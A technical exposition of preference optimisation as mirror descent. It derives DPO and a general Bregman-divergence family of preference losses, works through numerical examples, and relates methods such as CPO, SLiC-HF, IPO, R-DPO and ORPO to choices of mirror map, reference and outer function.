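# Preference optimisation as mirror descent: the losses that Bregman divergences produce

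## Preference data, direct preference optimisation and mirror descent

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a judgement about which response is better, and training makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known method of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback.

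DPO also limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Mirror descent, an optimisation method from the 1980s, works with a family of such measures called Bregman divergences, which includes KL. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) replaced KL with a general Bregman divergence and obtained a family of training losses, Mirror Preference Optimization, that includes DPO as a special case.

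### From comparisons to the DPO loss

Preference optimisation treats a language model as a policy π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response y to a prompt x. The data consist of triples (x, y_w, y_l), where y_w is the chosen response ("win") and y_l the rejected one ("lose"). In the standard procedure, developers first fine-tune a model on good example responses, then sample pairs of responses from it and ask people to mark the better one in each pair.

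To learn from such marks one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), a single number, and that the probability of a judge preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

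The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90 per cent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model is a strong simplification. For example, it cannot represent a group of judges who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

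Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two stages. Developers first fit a reward function to the comparisons, choosing the one that makes the recorded judgements most likely. They then train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over responses y that the policy itself produces, and

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

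Here π_ref is the reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts, and β > 0 is the penalty strength. A very large β keeps the policy very close to the reference. As β approaches zero, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever response has the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the learned reward is accurate only for text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

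The second stage is computationally demanding. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot differentiate the objective directly. Instead they use reinforcement learning, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples from the model throughout training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that in practice such algorithms maximise surrogates that only approximate the objective above.

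DPO removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. The idea behind it is that the penalised objective ties rewards and policies together. Each reward function has exactly one optimal policy, and the relation also runs backwards: given a policy and the reference, one can work out which reward the policy would be optimal for. This implicit reward is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model ignores any such amount, the implicit reward can take the place of the hidden one, and fitting the reward to the comparisons then means training the policy itself. The loss to minimise is

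L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ],

with the expectation now over the recorded triples. The quantity inside σ is the margin u, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the margin rises to 0.14 and the loss falls only to 0.63. For the margin to reach 2.2 with the same β, where the Bradley-Terry probability is 90 per cent, the odds between the two responses must shift by a factor of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. Because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, modest changes per token can produce this shift, about 12 per cent each if it is spread over 200 tokens of one response.

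Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF did, and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The two methods have the same exact solution, but this does not guarantee equal results from finite data. Alfano and colleagues, reviewing later comparisons, judge RLHF with fresh samples the stronger approach overall, though it is more complex and needs more computing.

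### Gradient steps and the cost of distance

The other half of the framing starts from ordinary gradient ascent. To make a function f larger, gradient ascent moves from the current point q to q + η∇f(q), where the gradient ∇f(q) points in the direction of steepest rise and η is the step size. The same new point is also the solution of a small optimisation problem:

maximise over p: ⟨∇f(q), p⟩ − (1/(2η)) ‖p − q‖².

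The brackets ⟨·,·⟩ denote the sum of products of matching entries. The first term replaces f with its tangent at q, a straight-line approximation that is reliable only near q. The second term penalises squared distance from q, and without it, minimising the tangent would send p to infinity. A small η strengthens this penalty and shortens the step.

Squared distance is a natural cost in ordinary space, but nothing forces the choice. Mirror descent keeps the problem as it stands and replaces the squared distance with a Bregman divergence D_h:

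maximise over p: ⟨∇f(q), p⟩ − (1/η) D_h(p, q).

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proposed mirror descent in their 1983 book *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*. The Bregman divergence it uses comes from Lev Bregman's 1967 paper on finding a point common to several convex sets.

A Bregman divergence starts from a mirror map h, which here is a strictly convex, differentiable function of a probability distribution. Strictly convex means that the graph of h curves upwards everywhere, so that it lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact. The divergence is the height of that gap. Draw the tangent to h at q, go to p, and measure how far h lies above the tangent there:

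D_h(p, q) = h(p) − h(q) − ⟨∇h(q), p − q⟩.

The gap is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. It can change when p and q are swapped, so it is not strictly a distance.

The word "mirror" refers to the gradient ∇h, which maps a distribution into a second space, the dual space. Mirror descent takes its gradient step there. It computes ∇h(q), adds η∇f(q), and maps the result back with the inverse of ∇h. If the result is not a probability distribution, a final projection moves it to the nearest one, as measured by D_h. Xiong, Fazel and Xiao (2024), in *Dual Approximation Policy Optimization*, present this two-stage procedure alongside the single penalised problem and note that both lead to the same point. Alfano and colleagues also require the gradient of a mirror map to reach every point of the dual space, so that the inverse exists everywhere.

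The first of the two standard mirror maps is negative entropy, h(p) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, whose gradient has entries log pᵢ + 1. Substituting h into the definition of the Bregman divergence gives Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) − Σ pᵢ + Σ qᵢ. Both distributions sum to one, so the last two terms cancel, leaving the KL divergence. The step in the dual space adds η∇f(q)ᵢ to log qᵢ, so the new pᵢ is proportional to qᵢ exp(η∇f(q)ᵢ). *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) presents this update under its usual name, exponentiated gradient descent.

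The second example is the sum of squares, h(p) = Σ pᵢ², whose gradient has entries 2pᵢ. Its divergence is the squared Euclidean distance Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², and mirror descent becomes gradient ascent followed by an ordinary projection onto the probability distributions. Many authors put a factor of ½ in front of h, which only rescales the step size.

An example with only two possible responses shows how the two distances differ. A policy starts with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), moves to (0.9, 0.1), and then moves to (0.99, 0.01).

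| Move | KL divergence | Squared Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| (0.9, 0.1) to (0.99, 0.01) | 0.071 | 0.016 |

The first move costs nearly the same under both. The second is much shorter in plain probability, and its squared distance is only a twentieth of the first. Its KL divergence is still about a fifth. KL therefore makes movement near the edge, where some probability is close to zero, relatively expensive. (Direction matters too: the KL divergence for the return from (0.9, 0.1) to even odds is 0.51.)

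The curvature of h explains the pattern. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) shows by a Taylor expansion that, for a small move, any Bregman divergence behaves like a squared distance weighted by the second derivatives of h at the starting point. For negative entropy these are 1/qᵢ, which grow without limit as qᵢ approaches zero. Shifting a small amount δ of probability from one of two responses to the other then gives a divergence of about 2δ² at even odds, 5.6δ² at (0.9, 0.1) and 50δ² at (0.99, 0.01). The squared distance is 2δ² at every starting point. A language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible texts, so nearly every response it could give has a probability close to zero, where the second derivatives of negative entropy are large.

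An older result also supports using entropy when the number of options is large. The monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that, with a suitable mirror map, the error of mirror descent after t steps on an n-dimensional problem of this type shrinks like √(log(n)/t), so it grows only slowly with n.

### The penalised objective as a single step

Preference optimisation connects to mirror descent because the expected reward is linear in the policy. For a given prompt and reward function, it equals Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y), a sum of probabilities weighted by fixed rewards, which *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) writes as an inner product of policy and reward. Its gradient is therefore the list of rewards. Mirror descent normally replaces the function with a linear approximation, and here that approximation is exact.

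One mirror-descent step from the reference policy therefore solves

maximise over π: ⟨r(x,·), π(·|x)⟩ − (1/η) D_h(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)).

With negative entropy as the mirror map and 1/η = β, the mirror descent objective is the RLHF objective. Mirror descent therefore reaches the optimal policy in a single step of size 1/β from π_ref. By the multiplicative update, this policy π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

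Changing the mirror map changes the result of the step. Suppose β = 1 and there are two responses, the first with a reward one unit higher than the second. The KL step moves the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.73, 0.27), and the squared-distance step moves them to (0.75, 0.25), which is nearly the same. The results differ more from (0.9, 0.1). The KL step gives (0.96, 0.04), but the squared-distance step raises the first probability to 1.15, and projection then gives (1, 0), so the second response has probability zero. A KL step never reduces a positive probability to zero, because it multiplies each probability by a positive factor.

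The identity is exact when the whole response counts as one action and the optimisation is over probabilities. In a task with many successive decisions, the policy also determines which situations arise later, so the expected reward is no longer linear in the policy. Xiong and colleagues point out that mirror-descent methods for such tasks use a rescaled version of the gradient. Training, however, adjusts the weights of a neural network, not the probabilities directly. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, for simple softmax policies, the expected reward is not even concave in the parameters. The "single step" describes where the optimum lies, but reaching it may take a great many weight updates.

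Reinforcement learning researchers knew of the connection well before DPO. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) credits Zimin and Neu with showing, in 2013, that an established policy-search algorithm with a relative-entropy constraint was a form of mirror descent. In preference learning, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) derives each KL-penalised update as a mirror-descent step, starting from the reference policy and repeating the step from each new policy. These works use only KL. *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already used general Bregman divergences to infer a reward, but from expert demonstrations rather than comparisons.

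Alfano and colleagues appear to have been the first to build preference losses on the general form. Their starting point is the objective

E[r(x, y)] − β D_h(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)),

with the mirror map left open, and they describe the resulting family as novel. Others have since arrived at the same objective. *DPO Unchained* (2025) reached a Bregman penalty by a separate route, through the theory of proper losses, which are scoring rules that reward honest probability forecasts. *Mind the Gap* (2026) takes the Bregman objective as the general setting to which its own results on DPO-style losses extend.

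## How a Bregman penalty becomes a preference loss

DPO obtains its implicit reward by solving the optimality condition of the KL-penalised objective for the reward in terms of the policy. A preference loss built on another Bregman divergence needs the same derivation with D_h in place of KL. The mirror map h determines whether a usable solution exists, in particular through how its gradient behaves as a probability approaches zero.

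### Potentials

A mirror map for n responses is a function of their n probabilities, and its slope with respect to one probability may depend on all the others. Alfano and colleagues use a narrower class, which applies the same rule to each probability separately. The class goes back to *Efficient Bregman Projections onto the Simplex* by Krichene and Bayen (2015), a paper on finding the probability distribution nearest to a given list of numbers.

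Each mirror map in the class comes from an ω-potential, an increasing and smoothly invertible function φ of one number. The inputs of φ run from minus infinity up to some limit, which may be infinite. Its outputs run from ω, which is zero or negative and may be minus infinity, up to plus infinity. The inverse potential φ⁻¹ goes the other way and turns a probability into a number on the input scale. The mirror map adds up integrals of φ⁻¹:

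h(p) = Σ_y ∫ φ⁻¹(s) ds, with s running from 1 to p(y).

One further condition, that the integral of φ⁻¹ from 0 to 1 is finite, keeps h finite where a response has probability zero.

Differentiation undoes the integral, so the entry of ∇h(p) for response y is simply φ⁻¹(p(y)). Since φ⁻¹ increases, h is strictly convex, as a mirror map must be. The Bregman divergence also splits into one term per response:

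D_h(p, q) = Σ_y ∫ [φ⁻¹(s) − φ⁻¹(q(y))] ds, with s running from q(y) to p(y).

Only differences of φ⁻¹ enter this formula, so adding a constant to φ⁻¹ leaves the divergence unchanged. For example, φ(z) = e^z and φ(z) = e^(z−1) have inverses log p and log p + 1, so both produce the KL divergence. The choice φ⁻¹(p) = 2p produces the squared Euclidean distance.

A single function of one variable, the potential, determines the whole mirror map, so the same potential works for any number of responses, and a computer can search for a good one. In *Learning mirror maps in policy mirror descent*, Alfano, Towers and colleagues (2024) searched for one on small grid-world tasks, using a one-layer neural network to represent φ⁻¹, with its output constrained to increase with its input.

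If ω = 0, φ is called a 0-potential. It takes only positive values, so φ⁻¹ is defined only for positive probabilities and falls to minus infinity as the probability goes to zero. The exponential function is an example. The potential for squared distance, φ(z) = z/2, is not a 0-potential because it also takes negative values, and its inverse is 0 at p = 0.

Power functions can give both types of potential. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which uses mirror steps to reweight groups of training examples, builds its mirror map from the sum of p^a with a above 1. The inverse potential is then p^(a−1)/(a−1), which stays finite at zero, so the steps can set a weight to exactly zero. This is useful in STaR-DRO because the method is meant to concentrate on a few groups. For a between 0 and 1, the same expression falls to minus infinity as p approaches zero, so it belongs to a 0-potential. With a = ½, φ⁻¹(p) = −2/√p.

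### Solving for the reward

The policy that maximises the penalised objective must satisfy two constraints: its probabilities must sum to one, and none of them may be negative. A Lagrangian handles both by adding a term for each constraint, weighted by a multiplier:

L = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y) − β D_h(π(·|x), π_ref(·|x)) − λ(Σ_y π(y|x) − 1) + Σ_y μ(y) π(y|x).

The multiplier λ, one per prompt, enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Each response also has a multiplier μ(y) ≥ 0, which enforces non-negativity. At the optimum, μ(y) π(y|x) = 0, a condition known as complementary slackness, so μ(y) = 0 for any response with positive probability.

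Where the derivatives exist, the derivative of L with respect to each probability must be zero at the optimum. The divergence contributes the difference between φ⁻¹ at the policy's probability and φ⁻¹ at the reference's, which gives

r(x, y) − β[φ⁻¹(π*(y|x)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y|x))] − λ + μ(y) = 0,

where π* is the optimal policy. This is nearly the desired result, since one can move everything but the reward to the other side. The obstacle is μ(y). It can differ from one response to the next, and nothing in the policy's probabilities reveals its size.

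With a 0-potential, the obstacle disappears. Suppose that the optimal policy gave some response probability zero. Shifting a sliver of probability to that response changes the expected reward at a finite rate, but it reduces the penalty at a rate that grows without limit as the sliver shrinks, because φ⁻¹ falls to minus infinity there. The shift would improve the objective, so the supposed optimum was not one. Every response must then have positive probability, every μ(y) is zero, and

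r(x, y) = β[φ⁻¹(π*(y|x)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y|x))] + c(x), with c(x) = λ.

This result is Theorem 3.1 of Alfano and colleagues, and the argument above is essentially their proof. The proof treats the whole response as a single choice, although one can also penalise individual tokens.

The theorem's second condition is that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. If π_ref(y|x) were zero, the divergence would infinitely penalise giving y any probability, so the policy would leave y at zero whatever its reward, and the formula would subtract minus infinity from minus infinity. Language models meet this condition because their final layer gives every token a positive probability. For KL, a weaker condition is enough in one direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that a policy is the optimum for its own implicit reward as long as the reference gives positive probability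 to everything the policy might produce.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had used the same reasoning in *Beyond Reverse KL* for f-divergences, a different family that measures distance through the ratio of the two probabilities. The Lagrangian avoids a difficulty they ran into with normalisation. For KL, one usually divides the probabilities by a constant Z(x) to make them sum to one, and the logarithm turns this division into a subtraction. With another function in place of the logarithm, Z(x) would stay inside the function. In the Lagrangian, normalisation enters from the start as an added term λ, which stays separate from the term that depends on the response, whatever the function. Their theorem has the same two conditions, and the chi-squared divergence and total variation both fail the one about zero.

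For KL, λ has a closed form, β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). For most other potentials one has to find it numerically, as the value at which the probabilities

π*(y|x) = φ(φ⁻¹(π_ref(y|x)) + (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

sum to one. The sum falls as λ rises, so repeated halving of an interval finds the right value. Krichene and Bayen show that the work grows in proportion to the number of entries, times the logarithm of the desired precision. For potentials that allow zeros, Alfano, Yuan and Rebeschini (2023), in *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization*, use the same form with any negative value replaced by zero. Such a search is quick for a game with a dozen possible moves. It is out of the question for a language model, where the sum runs over every text the model could write.

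Preference learning never has to compute it. Subtracting the formula for one response from the formula for another response to the same prompt removes c(x):

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β[φ⁻¹(π*(y_w|x)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_w|x)) − φ⁻¹(π*(y_l|x)) + φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_l|x))].

The right-hand side contains only four probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference, and each takes one forward pass to compute. The term c(x) cancels only because the two responses share a prompt. Responses to different prompts have different values of c(x), so the formula cannot be used to compare their rewards.

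The argument so far derives an optimal policy from a reward, but training adjusts a policy directly, so we also need to show that any policy is optimal for some reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows this for KL by rewriting the objective, and the same algebra works for the Bregman divergence D_h of any potential h. If r is the implicit reward of a policy π₁, the objective for any policy π equals a constant minus β D_h(π, π₁). The divergence is zero only at π = π₁, so π₁ is the unique optimum.

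### An example with three responses

In one example, a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their rewards are (1, 0, −1), and β = 1. The reward gap between the first and third responses is 2, and the formula should return this number from the optimal policy.

With KL, multiplying the reference probabilities by e, 1 and 1/e and dividing the products by their sum, 1.733, gives an optimal policy of about (0.784, 0.173, 0.042). The logarithm of the ratio to the reference is 0.45 for the first response and −1.55 for the third, a difference of 2. The constant c(x) is log 1.733, or 0.55, and adding it to 0.45 gives the first reward, 1.

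This also holds for penalties other than KL. With φ⁻¹(p) = −2/√p, a numerical search gives λ ≈ 0.61 and the policy (0.672, 0.220, 0.108). This policy moves less than the KL solution and leaves more than twice as much probability on the worst response. φ⁻¹ changes by 0.39 for the first response and by −1.61 for the third, so the difference is again 2.

With squared distance, by contrast, φ⁻¹(p) = 2p, and the equation without the multipliers μ(y) would give (1, 0.3, −0.3). These numbers sum to one, but the third is negative and so cannot be a probability. The true optimum is (0.85, 0.15, 0). The formula then gives a gap of 2(0.85 − 0.5) − 2(0 − 0.2) = 1.1 between the first and third responses, which is 0.9 less than the true gap of 2. The difference is the third response's multiplier μ, which can be nonzero because that response has probability zero. The formula gives the correct gap of 1 between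 the first and second responses, which both have positive probability.

| Inverse potential | β | Optimal policy | Recovered gap, first to third |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p (KL) | 1 | (0.784, 0.173, 0.042) | 2 |
| −2/√p | 1 | (0.672, 0.220, 0.108) | 2 |
| 2p (squared distance) | 1 | (0.85, 0.15, 0) | 1.1 |
| 2p (squared distance) | 3 | (0.667, 0.300, 0.033) | 2 |

No formula could correct the third row, because the policy doesn't determine the third reward. If that reward were −0.1 or −50 instead of −1, the optimal policy under squared distance would still be (0.85, 0.15, 0). The formula's result corresponds to a third reward of −0.1, the highest value consistent with this policy. *DPO Unchained* handles such cases by keeping the multiplier and adding it to the reward. This sum can be recovered from the policy, and it equals the reward wherever the probability is positive.

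Squared distance also causes a problem for training. At β = 1, the largest margin any policy can reach between these two responses is 1.4, when it puts all probability on the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2, judges would choose the first response 88 per cent of the time, but a margin of 1.4 corresponds to only 80 per cent, so no policy can fit such data. With a 0-potential, the margin has no upper limit because φ⁻¹ for the rejected response can decrease without bound.

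In this example, a stronger penalty removes the difficulty. All three probabilities stay positive once β exceeds 2.5, and at β = 3 the formula recovers the full gap. For language models, however, the required β is impractically large. Under squared distance, a response keeps positive probability only if β is greater than (λ − r(x, y)) / (2π_ref(y|x)). If a response has a reference probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, which is not unusual for a paragraph of text, and a reward one unit below λ, β would have to exceed 5 × 10⁴⁹. The 0-potential requirement therefore excludes squared distance in practice, even though it is the most familiar Bregman divergence.

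### From the margin to the loss

During training, the current policy π takes the place of π*. The margin of a recorded comparison is then

u = β[φ⁻¹(π(y_w|x)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_w|x)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l|x)) + φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_l|x))],

and training maximises the average of g(u) over the comparisons, where the outer function g is increasing. With φ⁻¹ = log and g = log σ this is DPO. Alfano and colleagues leave g open as well, on the grounds that fitting a reward to comparisons is a classification problem for which many outer functions can serve.

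Once π replaces π*, the current policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward. That reward changes with every update of the weights, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* points out for KL. Training therefore improves the fit between the implicit reward and the recorded judgements, rather than maximising a fixed reward.

For penalties other than KL, the margin also stops being a comparison of ratios. *Mind the Gap* describes the optimal policy under a Bregman penalty as linking rewards to probability ratios, which is right for KL because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose the probability of one response rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and that of another from 0.4 to 0.8. Both double, so under KL both implicit rewards rise by 0.69β. With φ⁻¹(p) = −2/√p, the first reward rises by 1.85β and the second by 0.93β, because the change in reward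 depends on the size of the probability as well as its relative change.

*DPO Unchained* raises a theoretical doubt about treating each probability separately. Its framework rests on proper losses, and it proves that with more than two responses, only the logarithmic loss is both proper and dependent solely on the probability of the response being scored. It warns that methods that depart from KL, including that of Alfano and colleagues, risk losing properness. This doubt seems to matter little for the margin. For instance, the score 2p(y) is not proper on its own, but subtracting the sum of all squared probabilities gives the Brier score, which is proper. That sum is the same for every response, so it cancels between two responses, as c(x) does, and both scores give the same margin.

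### Two steps, one step and a gradual change

Alfano and colleagues turn the margin into three kinds of training objective, which differ in where the reference comes from and how much ordinary imitation of good responses they include.

**The two-step form** takes the fine-tuned model as π_ref, as DPO does, and the second step is to

maximise E[g(u)],

with u as above. It stays closest to the theorem, because the penalty ties the policy to a model that already writes sensible text. The price is a second training stage, and the need to compute the probabilities of the reference as well as those of the policy.

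**The one-step form** takes the uniform distribution as its reference, so that every response has the same reference probability. The two reference terms in the margin are then equal and cancel, and no reference model is necessary. An SFT term, which raises the likelihood of the chosen response by itself, joins the preference term:

maximise E[ψ(π(y_w|x)) + κ g(φ⁻¹(π(y_w|x)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l|x)))].

Here ψ is an increasing function, usually the logarithm, and κ sets the weight of the preference term. Multiplying an inverse potential by the penalty strength β gives another inverse potential, so β can be absorbed into φ⁻¹ and no longer appears.

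A uniform reference changes what the penalty does. If there are n possible responses, every entry of ∇h at the uniform distribution equals φ⁻¹(1/n). The tangent term in the Bregman divergence is then this number multiplied by Σ_y π(y|x) − 1, which is zero, and what remains is

D_h(π, uniform) = h(π) − h(uniform).

The second part is a constant, so penalising the divergence is equivalent to penalising h. For KL, h is negative entropy, and the objective becomes the expected reward plus β times the entropy of the policy. Reinforcement learning researchers have long used this bonus to keep a policy from converging on one action too soon. For squared distance, h is the sum of squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent samples from the policy are the same. Other potentials give other measures of concentration, all lowest when the policy is uniform.

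In the example with three responses, KL with a uniform reference gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) instead of (0.784, 0.173, 0.042), a mild shift towards equal probabilities. Over all possible texts, however, a uniform distribution puts almost all its probability on gibberish, so staying close to it has no value in itself. The SFT term therefore has to keep the policy close to sensible text, as the fine-tuned reference does in the two-step form.

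The SFT term also guards against a weakness of the margin, which depends only on a difference between the two responses. Suppose both responses start at a probability of 0.01, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.001 and the rejected one to 0.0001. With φ⁻¹ = log, the margin improves by 2.3, even though the chosen response is now ten times less likely and the lost probability has gone to responses nobody has judged. Alfano and colleagues describe this drift towards unseen responses as a known problem of DPO. The SFT term penalises it directly, since log π(y_w|x) falls by the same 2.3.

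However, Theorem 3.1 supports only the preference term. Alfano and colleagues add the SFT term by hand and do not derive the sum of the two terms from a single penalised objective. The coefficient κ, which sets the balance between them, has to be chosen by experiment.

**The temporally aware form** shifts this balance during training:

maximise E[(1 − a(t)) ψ(π(y_w|x)) + a(t) g(φ⁻¹(π(y_w|x)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l|x)))],

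where t is the fraction of training completed and the weight a(t) rises with t. Training begins mostly as imitation and ends mostly as preference optimisation. Alfano and colleagues try three schedules, which give the preference term the following weights.

| Training completed | a(t) = t | a(t) = t² | a(t) = σ(20(t − 0.75)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00005 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
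| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.993 |

The third schedule is almost a two-step procedure in a single run. The first half is effectively fine-tuning, and the switch happens around the three-quarter mark. But the reference is still uniform, so after the switch no penalty ties the policy to the fine-tuned model, and only the shrinking SFT term still favours the chosen responses independently of the rejected ones.

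For their experiments, Alfano and colleagues fill in the general form with logarithms throughout. The SFT term is log π(y_w|x), and the preference term is

log σ(β(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)) − γ),

where β again appears explicitly and γ is a fixed target. With γ = 0, the gradient of this term with respect to the margin has already fallen to half its maximum when the two responses are equally likely. A positive γ moves that halfway point to a margin of γ, so training continues to push hard after the chosen response has overtaken the rejected one.

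## Existing methods as choices of distance

The general loss has four components to choose: the inverse potential φ⁻¹, the reference policy, the outer function g and the SFT term. DPO uses the logarithm for φ⁻¹, a fine-tuned reference, g = log σ and no SFT term. Several other methods correspond to other choices, and substituting a candidate φ⁻¹ and g into the margin shows how closely each method matches.

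*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists the losses of eight earlier methods beside its own. The formulas below follow that list, with the signs reversed so that training maximises them. Where a method has an SFT term, *SimPO* usually puts the weight on that term, whereas the one-step form puts κ on the preference term. Dividing the loss by the SFT weight converts it to the one-step convention.

### The logarithm with other outer functions

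Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which came out of work on machine translation, maximises

log π(y_w|x) + κ log σ(β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)).

CPO's preference loss is the one-step form with φ⁻¹(p) = β log p. Its mirror map is negative entropy, as in DPO, so both methods use the same distance. CPO differs from DPO only in using a uniform reference and adding an SFT term.

SLiC-HF, short for sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback, has the same mirror map, reference and SFT term as CPO. Its outer function is a hinge:

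g(u) = −max(0, δ − u), where u = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x).

This function rises linearly until the margin reaches δ, then stays flat. With δ = 1, the preference term stops affecting the policy once the chosen response is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one, and only the SFT term still changes it. The hinge is non-decreasing but not strictly increasing, so it departs slightly from what Alfano and colleagues require of g.

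IPO (identity preference optimisation) departs further. It keeps the KL divergence and the fine-tuned reference, but it has a fixed target for the margin. If β denotes its penalty strength, its outer function is

g(u) = −(u − ½)²/β².

Training moves the margin towards ½ from both sides. With β = 0.1, this target shifts the odds between the two responses by a factor of e⁵, about 148. Beyond that point g falls, so training reduces the margin even though the policy already ranks the pair correctly. *DPO Unchained* rules out such non-monotonic losses.

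This violation matters less in the framework of Alfano and colleagues. They justify an increasing g by proving that the best margin then has the same sign as the majority preference, but their proof uses only the condition that g(u) > g(−u) for every positive u. IPO satisfies this condition because g(u) − g(−u) = 2u/β², which is positive when u is, and the hinge satisfies it too.

R-DPO, a variant of DPO meant to prevent the policy from exploiting length, adds ρ(m_w − m_l) to the margin, where m_w and m_l are the numbers of tokens in the two responses and ρ is a constant. The extra term looks like a new ingredient, but the reference can absorb it, because

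β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + ρm = β log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) e^(−ρm/β))).

R-DPO is therefore DPO with a different reference, which multiplies the fine-tuned model's probability of a response by e^(−ρ/β) for every token. When ρ is positive, the penalty keeps the policy close to a version of the fine-tuned model shifted towards shorter responses. The reference's normalising constant depends only on the prompt, so it cancels.

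KTO does not fit at all because it learns from unpaired responses, which leaves no second response to the same prompt whose reward could cancel c(x). Instead, KTO compares each implicit reward with an estimate of the KL divergence.

### ORPO and the log-odds

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) designed *ORPO* to combine fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. In a pilot study, they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on chosen responses only. The probability of the rejected responses rose too, because the model had learned the general style of the dialogues, which both kinds of response share. They therefore added a term that contrasts the odds of the two responses, where the odds of a response with probability p are p/(1 − p).

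Alfano and colleagues write the resulting objective as

log π(y_w|x) + κ log σ(log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x)),

which is the one-step form with φ⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). The preference term has a small weight in practice: Hong and colleagues used a κ of 0.25 for Phi-2, 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for Mistral.

This choice of φ⁻¹ changes the distance. The integral of log(s/(1 − s)) is s log s + (1 − s) log(1 − s), which is zero at s = 1, so the mirror map is

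h(p) = Σ_y [p(y) log p(y) + (1 − p(y)) log(1 − p(y))].

Each term is the negative entropy of a yes-or-no question, namely whether the policy gives response y or some other response. Substituting h into the definition of the Bregman divergence gives

D_h(p, q) = Σ_y [p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) + (1 − p(y)) log((1 − p(y))/(1 − q(y)))].

The first terms add up to the KL divergence. The remaining terms measure the change in the probability of not giving each response. If there are only two responses, not giving one means giving the other, so D_h is exactly twice the KL divergence. If there are many responses and all are improbable, the remaining terms add up to about ½ Σ (p(y) − q(y))² (by Taylor expansion), which is tiny compared with the KL divergence for ordinary changes of policy.

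*DPO Unchained* derives the same mirror map from scoring rules. The loss under the corresponding rule is −log p(y) for the response y that occurs, plus −log(1 − p(y′)) for every response y′ that does not. This rule is proper for any number of responses.

The log-odds do not quite meet Alfano and colleagues' definition of a potential, however, because their inverse, the sigmoid, has outputs that stop at 1, and the definition requires outputs that run up to infinity. The derivation still holds because it only needs probabilities below 1. The log-odds fall to minus infinity as a probability goes to zero, so every response keeps a positive probability, and with two or more responses none can reach 1. A suitable multiplier λ also exists, because the sum of n sigmoids rises continuously from 0 to n as λ falls, and so equals 1 for some λ.

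The earlier example with three responses and β = 1 confirms this. A numerical search gives λ ≈ 0.24 and the policy (0.681, 0.252, 0.067). The log-odds change by 0.76 for the first response and by −1.24 for the third. The difference between these changes is 2, so the formula recovers the true reward gap.

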